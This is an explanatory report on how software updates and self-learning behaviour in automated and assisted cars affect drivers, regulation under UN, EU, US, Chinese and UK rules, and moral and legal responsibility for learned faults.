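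Eriksson and Stanton want designers of systems that give a warning to allow for the whole range of drivers instead of the average one. Eriksson cautions that a lead time as short as seven seconds could make people swerve or brake harshly in an ordinary handover. An update that shortened the warning from 30 seconds to ten might therefore suit most drivers but endanger the slowest.

### When car and driver adapt to each other

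So far, the driver has adapted to the car, but the system in General Motors' patent application would also adapt to the driver. If she tends to brake late, it might prompt her earlier, then prompt her less as she improves. That would be a good use of in-service adaptation because the driver would become more capable.

The same arrangement can also make her less attentive. Suppose her glances away from the road become 0.1 seconds longer, and the car lengthens its following gap by 0.1 seconds to compensate. She feels safer and lengthens her glances by half of what the car added, so the car lengthens the gap again by the same amount as her glances. If this continues, her glances and the gap both settle at 0.2 seconds longer than they were at the start. If she instead lengthens her glances by the full amount the car adds each time, both keep growing until the car reaches its maximum gap.

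A developer would also find it hard to tell whether the driver or the car had adapted. Fewer near-collisions could mean that the driver has improved, or that the car is compensating for a driver who has got worse. The difference would become clear when the driver borrowed another car or when a software release reset her own. A patent application is not evidence that General Motors has built such a system or that it would work.

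### Notices and practice

Notifying drivers of a change is the simplest remedy, but the evidence that written information helps is modest. *The impact of a priori information on drivers’ mental models* (2024) reports that complete information before the first automated drive helped drivers rely on the automation appropriately, but did not affect how quickly or how well they took over. Zhang and colleagues summarise an experiment by Boelhouwer and colleagues (2019) in which information from owner's manuals did not help drivers decide when to take over. A notice may therefore affect when people use a system more than how well they correct its errors.

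The content of an update notice probably matters. Mason, Carney and colleagues recommend in *Mapping Comprehension of ADAS across Different Road Users* that education should prioritise a system's limitations. "The car may now brake late for vehicles joining from slip roads" is more useful to a supervising driver than "improved motorway driving". But a developer can write such a sentence only after finding the new weakness, and may prefer to fix it before the release.

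There is better evidence that practice improves drivers' knowledge than that it improves their behaviour. Zhang and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 60 people, and tested everyone in a driving simulator after training. In the first, all participants learned what the systems do, how to switch them on and off, and where they fail. One group also got feedback on its answers to questions, and another also learned about distraction and excessive trust. In the second, half the participants trained by video and half in a real car. Within each half, some watched a demonstration and others practised.

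Every kind of training generally improved knowledge. Feedback helped most in the first experiment, and training in a car helped more than video in the second. But the researchers found no evidence that any of it significantly improved decisions about switching the systems off where they would not work reliably. With about 15 to 20 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate benefit. A driver can look up quickly and still make the wrong decision, so these results do not contradict the experiment by Shaw and colleagues, in which trained drivers gave the road their full attention sooner.

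Practice for an update would have to include the new kind of error, which nobody should stage on a public motorway. A short video or simulator exercise could present it safely. Zhang and colleagues saw some signs that video training improved decisions across a wider range of situations, while in-car training helped mainly in situations like those practised, but they consider these findings inconclusive.

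People also have to use the training. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) held an expert workshop, focus groups and an on-road experiment to find out how to design training that drivers will use. Research results may also overstate the benefit of the education most owners receive. According to the National Academies' *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education and Outreach* (2025), organisations mostly offer general educational material, whereas most materials in research studies train participants to a particular level of competence. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Consumer Education and Training for Vehicle Automation* (2026) describes consumer education as only one way to promote appropriate use, alongside the design of the controls and displays.

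### Showing, resetting and refusing changes

Displaying what the car has learned, as Genesis does, would let a driver check her mental model without reading a manual. The closest evidence comes from the Tesla interviews, in which Suryana and colleagues found that some drivers compared the objects on the screen with what they could see themselves, and felt safer because they knew what the car had detected. This supports showing drivers information, but the screen showed what the car was detecting at that moment, not how its behaviour had changed. Drivers who feel safer also may not catch more errors.

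A reset returns the car to settings the developer has tested, but the change is sudden. After a year with a car that adapted to her, a driver might find the factory version unfamiliar, and it could brake later than she expects. The car should therefore show her what will change before she confirms the reset, and perhaps keep a longer gap to the vehicle ahead for the first few trips. There seems to be no experiment on how drivers behave after a reset.

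A driver who refuses a change keeps a mental model that is still correct. If she knows exactly where the old version fails, she may be safer with it for a while than with a better version she does not know. But she also keeps the faults that the release corrects, and exposes other road users, who had no say, to them. Tesla's partly optional Autopilot remedy has already raised this concern.

A reasonable compromise would let drivers postpone changes to comfort or style, while safety corrections install as soon as the car is parked. Developers could easily do this for separate settings such as the following gap. It is much harder when retraining one network both softens the braking and improves pedestrian recognition, since the driver would have to accept or refuse both changes together.

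## Rules on approval, updates and recalls

Some countries require a carmaker to get permission before it changes how its cars drive, while others let it make the change first and hold it accountable afterwards. The table compares the main regimes on whether behaviour may change without a new approval, whom the company must tell, who monitors the cars, and who can order a change reversed.

| Regime | Change without new approval? | Whom must the company tell? | Who monitors? | Who can order a reversal? |
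|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulations | Yes, if it does not affect what the authority approved | The approval authority, if it does; the vehicle's user | The manufacturer, which reports to the authority | The authority can withdraw its approval; national law governs recalls |
| European Union | As under the UN regulations | As under the UN regulations, plus authorities if there is a serious risk | The manufacturer and national authorities | National authorities and the European Commission |
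| United States | Yes, since federal law requires no approval | NHTSA, about safety defects and certain crashes | The manufacturer and NHTSA | NHTSA; states can also restrict driverless cars |
| China | Minor changes after filing; changes to Level 3 and above need approval | The industry ministry, and the market regulator for recalls | The manufacturer and both agencies | The market regulator |
| United Kingdom, once its 2024 Act is fully in force | Depends on the conditions of authorisation | The government | The authorised company and the government | The government |

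Almost all of these rules assume that a company makes the change. They cover design updates in some detail but provide much less guidance on cars that adjust themselves.

### How a release passes through Regulation 156

European countries, Japan and many others use type approval, in which a public authority examines and approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Many of the requirements come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Countries that apply a UN regulation under a 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals under that regulation.

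UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, requires the manufacturer to have a software update management system, meaning a set of procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates. An authority audits the procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The regulation also sets requirements for the vehicle. According to Connected Automated Driving, the EU's General Safety Regulation made the UN rules on software updates and cybersecurity mandatory.

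For each software update, a carmaker has to work out which approved systems it affects, whether it changes anything their approval depended on, and whether it adds or enables a function the car did not have at approval. If an update changes only the colours of the navigation map, the company just has to record it. If it makes the car brake later for merging traffic, the company may have to submit it to the approval authority, which can accept the change, extend the existing approval or require new tests.

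Each approved system can have a software identification number. If a change leads to an extension or a new approval, the manufacturer must change the number, so an inspector can check whether a car has the software that the authority approved. But the manufacturer first judges which changes are relevant. If this regulation had applied to Waymo, the authority would have had no reason to look until Waymo's engineers realised that better predictions could affect how their cars behave around school buses.

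Regulation 156 also requires the manufacturer to inform the user of an over-the-air update's purpose and any changes to the car's functions, though this notice may not show where the driver needs to watch more closely. If an installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This protects the driver if a download is interrupted, but not if an update installs correctly and makes the car drive worse.

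The definition of a software update matters most for in-service adaptation. Regulation 156 defines it as a package that upgrades software to a new version, which can include changing configuration parameters. A car that shortens its own following gap receives no package, and its software version stays the same. Two cars can therefore have the same software identification number while one follows at 1.2 seconds and the other at 1.6. The authority can control that difference only when it approves the system that learns.

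### What Regulation 171 asks of driver assistance

UN Regulation 171 covers "driver control assistance systems", which the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, equates with SAE Level 2. The system must monitor whether the driver is engaged, give increasingly urgent warnings if she is not, and respond if she stays unavailable. The manufacturer must inform users about the system's limits and avoid encouraging them to rely on it too much.

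After sale, the manufacturer has to monitor the system in use, report safety-critical events to the approval authority and notify it of modifications to the approved type. The authority then decides whether the modified vehicle still complies or needs more testing. A release that lets the car start lane changes by itself would clearly need this examination. It is much less clear whether a release that retrains the lane-keeping network but adds no function would need it, even though drivers may find that change harder to notice.

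These duties suit design updates reasonably well, because an authority can compare a release with the events that follow it. But if each car has learned its own driving style, an authority that receives reports of late braking cannot tell from the version number what the cars had in common.

### Regulation 185 and the global rules for ADS

In June 2026 the World Forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles, partly to prevent countries from each taking a different approach. The countries involved belong to different agreements, so there are two texts with largely the same requirements.

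Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval under the 1958 agreement. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, began a six-month period for objections. Unless enough countries object, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States and China. It does not automatically become national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to begin a national process to adopt all or part of the regulation, and must give written reasons if it finds it cannot.

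GlobalAutoRegs summarises the main duties in the global regulation. A manufacturer must have a safety management system that governs how it finds and controls risks. It must test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and keep monitoring and reporting after deployment. It must also write a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market.

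The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted both texts told the World Forum that they rely more on these three elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). This makes sense for driving, since a car could pass a fixed set of tests and fail at a junction that nobody included. But it also means that after an update, engineers have to find every claim in the safety case whose evidence came from the old software, rather than just repeat a fixed test. For example, a claim that the car stays behind a stopped school bus may rest on drives with an earlier prediction module, and someone has to notice that the new module makes those drives poor evidence.

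Late in the drafting, participants were still discussing how far the rules should deal with artificial intelligence and updates. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* (2025) lists a UK proposal from November 2025 to delete a paragraph on validating software updates. In December, OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and their suppliers, proposed clarifying the draft's statement on the use of artificial intelligence. The working party approved the draft in January 2026.

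Both subjects remain open after adoption. The work programme for the next phase, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes "software parameter adaptation", "system updates and thresholds" and end-to-end systems. Software parameter adaptation could cover anything from settings for a particular country to a following gap that the car learns, so the UN rules may eventually address in-service adaptation under that item. "Thresholds" presumably concerns how large a change must be before it affects the approval. Binding rules on either item are unlikely soon, since the group's mandate, according to GlobalAutoRegs, provides for intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029.

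The European Commission has also proposed amendments that would help clarify who can reverse a change. In an October 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it proposes requiring a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and explicitly linking monitoring results to corrective action and review of the approval. Without such links, a company could report every incident correctly and its approval could still remain unchanged. The Commission also wants to divide responsibilities between the manufacturer, which designs the ADS, and the operator, which runs the service, a division that would matter for a taxi company that did not write its own driving software.

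### Two proposals for software that learns

The World Forum's earlier guidance, UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), recommends assessing AI systems before deployment. It also says that updates from AI functions should not "significantly modify certified functions" without a return to certification. During drafting, its sponsors changed the title from "resolution" to "guidance document" to reflect how immature the subject was, so the recommendations are not binding.

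Authorities would struggle to enforce a stronger version today. The UK and Germany proposed a new expert group in 2025 because manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions. According to UNECE's *AI* (2025), approval authorities and their testing organisations had no frame of reference for auditing how companies develop such systems. Sweden's representative said in March 2026 that authorities would eventually need to know how to assess the use of AI.

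The group has since drafted a catalogue of risks. A version from April 2026, described by GlobalAutoRegs, listed 23, from poisoned training data to concept drift, in which the right response to what a system observes changes over time. For example, if a city starts allowing cyclists to turn right at red lights, a red light no longer means a cyclist will stop. The UK wanted to add organisational risks, such as poor control of changes and too little independence between the people who build a system and those who check it. The group's draft reference document says regulators may need to examine whether current rules deal adequately with testing and updating AI.

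In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would operate alongside the existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it would cover a company's data, model development, testing, control of changes and monitoring in use. An authority would audit these processes. Regulators could then avoid writing AI tests for each product, and the company would not need a new approval for each model update.

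Read broadly, the Dutch proposal conflicts with the 2024 guidance when a retrained model significantly changes an approved function. Suppose a developer retrains its network so that the car passes cyclists more closely on narrow streets. Under the guidance, the change might have to go back for certification. Under the proposal, the company could release it if its procedures had handled the retraining properly. The guidance and the proposal can coexist only if someone defines which changes are significant.

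Japan's October paper starts from a technology, end-to-end systems. Japan sees advantages in their flexible responses to traffic and lower dependence on detailed maps. But it is concerned that investigators cannot see how these systems decide, and may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause after an accident. It proposed that regulators identify the issues and discuss whether such systems need separate requirements before considering amendments.

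According to GlobalAutoRegs, participants in a later discussion agreed that the framework of Regulation 185 generally works for end-to-end systems and that these systems should not be a special case. They also recognised that it is important to explain a system's behaviour and find root causes. Japan now proposes moving to the second step, and the subject is on the agenda for the group's December 2026 meeting in The Hague.

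Finding the cause of a failure matters for updates as well as for accident investigations. If a company cannot show why an end-to-end network drove into a closed lane, an authority has less reason to think that the retrained version will handle other arrangements of cones, and could reasonably ask for more varied tests.

### The European Union and the reach of the AI Act

Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set the EU's own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The original rules covered driverless vehicles in a predefined area, journeys between fixed points and automated valet parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended them in March 2026. The rules do not cover ordinary driver assistance.

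The original text on EUR-Lex requires the manufacturer to document that the ADS is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios "during the ADS lifetime". This also covers the releases that the car receives after approval. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system.

Under the EU's general law on vehicle approval, a manufacturer has to tell the approval authority without delay about changes to the information on which the approval is based. The authority decides whether the change needs a revised or extended approval, or a new one. Manufacturers also have to report serious risks. National authorities can require corrections, restrict sales or order a recall, and the Commission can act across the Union. Authorities can therefore force a manufacturer to reverse a change even if its own monitoring has found nothing wrong.

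The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk AI system. A modification is substantial if it changes the system's intended purpose, or if the provider did not plan it in the initial assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements. When a system continues to learn after sale, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

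If this rule applied to cars, a developer could document that the following gap may vary between 1.0 and 2.0 seconds, describe how the car learns it and show that every permitted gap is safe. A car whose gap changed from 1.2 to 1.6 seconds would then need no new assessment, which gives developers a reason to limit what the car can learn. If a fault let the gap fall to 0.7 seconds, the developer could not rely on the exemption.

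But the AI Act does not apply this rule to vehicles directly. Lawmakers exempted vehicle approval and some other areas of product law from most of the Act because these areas already had detailed procedures. The Commission must still take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules for automated vehicles under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019). These requirements include human oversight, record-keeping, accuracy and robustness. Developers of systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs, as might happen if a car trained on its own mistakes.

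The AI Act's rule on changes determined in advance is in a different part of the Act, the part on assessment procedures, which the Commission does not have to take into account. A carmaker therefore cannot use the rule to justify in-service adaptation today. The Commission could still adopt the same idea in vehicle law, which would probably be more useful than applying the Act's general procedures to cars.

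The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving had already addressed self-learning vehicles in the 20 rules it published in 2017. Rule 18 allows learning systems in vehicles, including systems that learn in use, if and to the extent that they make driving safer. Under the rule, developers should not deploy self-learning systems unless they meet the safety requirements for functions that control the vehicle and do not undermine the commission's other rules. The commission also recommended giving relevant scenarios to a neutral body, which could build a central catalogue and develop common standards and acceptance tests.

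The rule is non-binding advice to carmakers. Under it, learning should improve safety, not just avoid harm. Learning the steering response of a car with new tyres could meet that condition. Copying how quickly a driver likes to accelerate mostly makes the car more pleasant, and would not clearly qualify. A looser reading would allow comfort features that stay within safe limits. That seems more sensible for a mild driving style, but the commission's wording favours the stricter reading.

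The proposed central catalogue is still a good idea. If one company's cars misread a police officer's signals, other companies could test their own cars on the same scenario before those cars make the same mistake. The catalogue would also let an authority test a company's cars on scenarios the company did not choose.

### The United States acts mostly after the fact

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards and may then sell them without NHTSA approval. The standards cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but not whether an ADS can drive safely through a city.

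A company can therefore install a retrained driving network on its whole fleet without federal permission. However, it may not knowingly disable equipment that a federal standard requires, and it has to recall vehicles that have a safety defect. If the company and NHTSA disagree about the defect, the agency can investigate and order a recall, which the company can contest in court. The remedy can be an over-the-air update, as it was in Tesla's rolling-stop recall.

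Under this system, a correction can reach cars in days, and nobody has to decide in advance which updates are significant. But the public is exposed to a bad release until someone recognises the defect, and NHTSA also has to learn of it. Companies must report certain crashes involving ADS or Level 2 systems. NHTSA has asked to renew that requirement for three years, with changes meant to reduce the burden and focus on safety-critical information. The agency can learn from a crash report that something went wrong, but the report does not list the changes made before the crash.

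In-service adaptation, like a release, is lawful in this system because nobody has to approve it. If some cars learned to follow others dangerously closely, NHTSA could treat the learning method as the defect, even if most cars had learned nothing dangerous. The recall might reset every car and narrow the permitted range of adaptation. Proving the defect would be harder than with a release shared by all cars, because a typical car of the same model might behave well in every test.

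NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a docket (a public file for comments) on 31 July 2026 and plans to accept them until 31 July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a paper the agency presented in October, NHTSA will publish drafts on single topics and later combine them. Possible chapters include safety cases, safety management, remote assistance, roadworks, and continuous monitoring and improvement after deployment. If companies follow the guidance, their practice could come to resemble what the UN rules require. But they are free to ignore it, and NHTSA could not order a recall just because a company had done so.

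State governments have their own powers over driverless services. California's freeway ban, for instance, kept Waymo off some roads although there had been no federal finding about its software.

### China and the United Kingdom

China requires carmakers to file over-the-air updates with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology before installing them. The procedure the ministry introduced in 2022 depends on what the update changes. Minor updates only need to be filed. If an update alters technical parameters relevant to the vehicle's approval, the company first has to show that the car still complies. Updates to automated driving functions at Level 3 and above need the ministry's approval.

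In February 2025, the ministry and the State Administration for Market Regulation tightened the rules on updates, telling companies to test updates fully, avoid frequent ones and not use them to conceal defects. If an update removes a safety defect, the company must file it with the market regulator as a recall. A mandatory national standard on software updates has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. These rules make speed less of an advantage for Chinese carmakers used to adding driving features every month. China is basing its ADS rules on the draft global regulation, with provisions its representative described as additional and more detailed.

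The UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 adds an authorisation to ordinary type approval. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if the vehicle can drive safely and legally without human monitoring. A named company, the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives, including after sale. If the vehicle stops meeting the requirements, the government can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and it can fine the company or order it to put things right. Much of this still depends on secondary legislation, and the government has aimed for full implementation in the second half of 2027.

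The Act could suit learning vehicles better than a single approval at the time of sale, because the authorised company remains responsible for how the car drives after it is sold. How the Act works in practice will depend on the conditions the government attaches. For example, the government could require notice of every release, or only of those that widen the operational design domain.

### Approving the change or approving the organisation

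Regulators who want a separate approval for each significant change argue that someone outside the company should examine the new behaviour before the public is exposed to it. A developer may be under pressure to release an update it has promised to customers, and an authority does not share that pressure. The approval also records which version the authority examined and what evidence it accepted.

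This takes time, and delay can be dangerous too. Waymo began to install its school-bus correction on 5 November 2025, six days after deciding on it. If an authority had needed ten weeks to review the correction, Waymo would have had to keep the old software in its cars until mid-January or suspend part of its service. However, a review might have stopped the August release that introduced the fault, but only if the assessor had thought to test a car waiting beside a school bus.

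The value of reviewing each release depends heavily on the assessor's skill, as a rough calculation shows. If a developer issues a release every six weeks and one in 20 makes something important worse, an authority that catches half of the bad ones stops one release in 40, or about one every four and a half years. It also delays the other 39 by the length of the review, and some of those contain safety corrections. The review could still be worthwhile if the bad release would have killed people. But an authority with no frame of reference for auditing AI may catch far fewer than half.

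Supporters of approving the organisation would rather audit the process that produces all 40 releases. The auditor checks whether engineers analyse the effects of a change, test it independently, install it in stages and respond to incidents. The company can then correct a fault quickly. Certification of the update management system under Regulation 156 already works this way, and the Dutch proposal would extend the approach to AI.

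A company with good procedures can still produce bad software. An auditor may find that the company runs regression tests on every release without discovering that those tests include no school buses. Procedures can also deteriorate after the audit, which is why the UK wanted the AI group's catalogue to include that risk. If only the company examines a change, the authority learns of a mistake at about the same time as the public.

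Organisational approval also becomes complicated when several companies and countries are involved. In September 2026, carmakers' and suppliers' associations objected to a plan that would require the same authority to certify a company's management system and approve its vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they argued that companies would need two or three approvals of the same system, and asked what would happen to the other certificates if someone challenged one. This matters because a flaw in the update process casts doubt on every model that depends on it.

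A similar difficulty arises when a supplier develops the ADS. The UK has examined whether an authority could approve the ADS as a separate unit that several carmakers could install. This would avoid repeated assessments, but the UK's paper warns that the supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could be unclear. If the supplier retrained the network, each carmaker would need to know enough about the change to judge its effect on their own vehicles, which may have different brakes or cameras.

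*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* reports a proposal by workshop participants for real-time assessment, called dynamic safety certification. This would avoid both a long wait for every release and complete reliance on the company's procedures. An assessor could run a hidden set of scenarios on each release overnight, then follow its results on the road. The assessor would need access to the software, a simulator that represents the vehicle accurately and the authority to stop a release. None of the main regimes yet provides this routinely.

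The rules could therefore depend on the type of change. Regulators could require separate approval when a company adds a function, widens the operational design domain or replaces the driving network with a different design, and let it use audited procedures for smaller corrections. Changes that only restrict the car, such as keeping it off freeways or switching off a faulty function, should be allowed to take effect immediately and be reviewed afterwards. Such restrictions can have side effects, but waiting for approval is usually more dangerous.

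The threshold for a significant change needs a fixed baseline. Suppose a company shortens its cars' following gap by 3 per cent in each release, and the authority requires approval for any change above 10 per cent. If the company compares each release with the one before, no release exceeds the threshold, even though eight releases shorten a gap of 1.6 seconds to 1.25. If it compares each release with the last version the authority approved, the fourth release needs approval.

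### What would fit a car that adapts itself

Neither approach transfers directly to in-service adaptation. An authority cannot approve each change if thousands of cars make small changes every day. Approving the organisation does not solve this, because its engineers do not review each change either.

For a few learned values, the best approach is to approve the permitted changes in advance, as happens under the AI Act for the products it covers. The authority would examine the learning method, the range of values and the evidence that the whole range is safe. For a following gap, the approval would also have to state the speeds and braking assumptions that this evidence depends on. Any change to the method or the range would be a design update and go through the ordinary procedure.

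An approval of this kind should also cover how to undo what a car has learned. Each car would need to keep its factory values, record what it has learned and accept a reset from the manufacturer. Otherwise the authority's main remedy might be to switch the whole function off. Remote termination, one of the categories in the UK's October paper on remote support for ADS, disables ADS features until someone rescinds the order. That would stop the danger, but it would also remove the function from every car that had learned nothing wrong.

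Driving networks that train themselves are much harder to approve in advance, because nobody can test every combination of their parameters. If the network resets after each scene, an authority could assess the frozen release and its adaptation method together. If it keeps learning for months, the authority would need something close to the continuous certification that the workshop participants wanted, and would have to do it separately for each car. Until someone can do that, regulators have good reason to allow lasting changes to a driving network only through a release.

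## Who is responsible for learned behaviour

If a car that has learned to follow more closely runs into the car ahead, one party may be to blame and another may have to pay the people injured. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that it would be unjust to blame anyone for some of the things that learning machines do. Most later work starts from this argument.

### The responsibility gap

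The argument has four steps:

1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. A machine that learns in use acts on rules that it has changed since it left the factory. Nobody wrote these rules, and nobody can predict them in detail.
3. For some of the machine's acts, neither the maker nor the operator therefore has the knowledge and control that responsibility requires.
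4. Nobody is justly responsible for those acts.

When an ordinary machine causes harm, either its operator or its maker is usually responsible. In Matthias's account, the operating manual describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it. Someone who burns down her house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode.

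A manual cannot describe in advance what a machine will do after it has learned. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. He also imagines a robot pet that learns to gallop to save battery power and then injures a child. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its maker cannot remove them all as a programmer would remove bugs. Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, so it has to address the gap they leave in its morality and laws.

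### Testing the argument on a following gap

Suppose a self-learning car has shortened its following gap to 0.7 seconds, about 19 metres at 100 km/h, and hits the car ahead when that car brakes hard. No engineer chose the 0.7-second gap, and the driver may not have noticed the change.

Blame does seem to require knowledge, but the knowledge need not be very specific. If a developer has sold 200,000 cars and expects one in 1,000 to learn a dangerous gap, it knows that about 200 will be dangerous, even if it cannot tell which. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of this kind because it does not guarantee that a particular machine will avoid errors. That is true, but people often deserve blame for taking a known risk. Someone who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street deserves blame even if they do not know whom they will hit.

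Matthias's claim that nobody can predict the rules is also weak here. A following gap is a single number, so the developer could have set a minimum of 1.0 second. A developer that set no minimum could have foreseen the danger, and if a programming error let the gap fall below a set minimum, that error is an ordinary fault. The claim is much more plausible for a network that retrains thousands of parameters on the road, because nobody can list in advance what it might learn.

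Now suppose that a release introduced the 0.7-second gap in every car. If an engineer entered the number, somebody wrote the rule. If the gap came from retraining a network, nobody wrote it, but the parameters were fixed and the developer could have tested them. Matthias accepts that tests can indirectly reveal what a trained network does, but he thinks they cannot fully do so for a machine that keeps learning, because its contents keep changing. Pointing to the team that tested and approved the behaviour therefore answers his argument well when the behaviour came from a design update, but not when it came from in-service adaptation.

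Even a fixed software release can have a fault that reasonable tests miss, such as following too closely only behind motorcycles in heavy rain. Perhaps nobody is to blame for the first crash. But engineers can then reproduce the fault, and if the company leaves the release on the road, it has knowingly chosen to do so. A car that keeps learning may no longer have the fault by the time anyone examines it.

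### Blame for the decision to let a car learn

Another view is that responsibility can rest on earlier decisions. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but people blame him for deciding to drink and drive. Similarly, a developer can be held responsible for deciding to let its cars learn, choosing the learning method and setting the limits.

Matthias concedes part of this in a note. He accepts that the maker might be responsible for selling learning lifts if the manual does not warn properly of the dangers, but adds that there may have been no safe alternative. He was thinking of tasks such as coordinating 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. For a car's following gap, the obvious alternative is to keep it fixed. Letting the car learn is therefore a choice, so this reply applies well to in-service adaptation.

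The reply is weaker if the developer took every reasonable precaution and the harm was very unlikely. Then perhaps nobody is to blame, as when a well-maintained tyre bursts. Matthias himself says that society already accepts some accidents as nobody's fault and shares the cost, for example through insurance. Learning machines might make such accidents more common, but it is less clear that they create a new kind of moral problem.

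### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think Matthias described only one of four problems. The table lists all four, as summarised by Santoni de Sio and colleagues and by Calvert and colleagues, and illustrates each with the car that follows at 0.7 seconds.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody can fairly take the blame for the harm | No engineer chose the gap or could have expected it |
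| Moral accountability | People cannot understand and explain the behaviour of a system they are part of | The driver cannot tell an injured passenger why the car was so close |
| Public accountability | Officials cannot explain decisions to the public | The approval authority cannot explain why it accepted the system |
| Active responsibility | People lack the awareness, ability or motivation to meet their duties beforehand | Nobody on the team thinks it is their job to check what the cars have learned |

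Learning is only one cause of these gaps in responsibility. Others are networks that nobody can interpret, large numbers of people who each contribute a little, and engineers who do not recognise their duties, so a frozen network can leave gaps too. For example, after a bad release leads to a crash, a company may be able to name the manager to blame for approving it but not explain why an end-to-end network followed the vehicle ahead so closely.

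Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also criticise remedies that address only part of the problem, such as making AI easier to explain or giving it legal personhood. Their analysis covers both in-service adaptation and design updates, but is more useful for finding gaps in responsibility than for deciding whom to blame after a particular crash.

### Gaps in control, and gaps that may be welcome

The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, a harm caused by an autonomous machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of someone such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator. They think the real problem is a control gap, which occurs when a machine controls its own behaviour too poorly to keep the risk morally acceptable.

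This works equally well for a gap the car learned and one it was released with, because 0.7 seconds is too short in either case. It also points the developer to something it can fix. But someone still has to find out whether the risk is acceptable, which is the hardest part for a fleet of cars that have all learned different things. This approach may also give too little weight to the people who were hurt, who often want an explanation as well as a safer car. Santoni de Sio and colleagues add that people may be less motivated to prevent harm when responsibility is unclear.

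John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. In a tragic choice, where every option wrongs someone, leaving the decision to a machine could spare a person heavy guilt. A car that cannot avoid hitting one of two people might be an example. Choosing how far to stay behind the car ahead is not a tragic choice, since a safer gap takes up only a little road space and perhaps adds a few seconds. Danaher's argument therefore applies little to most in-service adaptation, and even less to design updates, which engineers can consider for weeks. Calvert and colleagues also object that the world does not currently work without human responsibility, least of all in traffic.

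### What the maker has to pay for in the EU

Compensation need not depend on blame. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), requires injured people to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A carmaker can therefore owe compensation for a learned fault even if Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame.

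The directive applies to products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 clarified this date. The 1985 directive still covers older products. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring the necessary national laws into force, and may not make them stricter or more lenient except where the directive allows it.

The *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A car is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. The directive's explanatory recitals add that a manufacturer that gives a product the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when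 that behaviour causes harm. The maker of Matthias's lift could not escape liability just by showing that it had not predicted what the lift would learn.

Normally, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably arose after sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software within its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control as long as it can send updates. The recitals mention machine-learning algorithms alongside updates as a source of later defects. If a car sold in 2027 learns a dangerous gap in 2029, or receives one in an update that year, its maker therefore cannot defend itself by showing that the gap was safe at first.

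The source of the fault still affects what victims can prove. If a court has found one product defective, it may find others in the same production series defective without examining each. This helps victims when the fault is in a release that is the same in every car. When the fault arose through a car's own learning, it helps only if the defect is in the learning method that the cars share.

Continuous learning can also affect the time limit for compensation claims. A victim's right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product reached the market, but a "substantial modification" starts a new period, and the recitals accept that continuous learning can cause one. Where safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee it in the initial risk assessment, it alters the product's performance, purpose or type, and it makes the product more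 dangerous or dangerous in a new way. A drop in the gap to 0.7 seconds might qualify, while a foreseen increase to 1.6 seconds would not. The AI Act has a similar exception for foreseen changes, which *Recital 128* explains. If the gap shrinks by 2 per cent after each trip, however, the modification may have no clear date, as it would if it came with a release.

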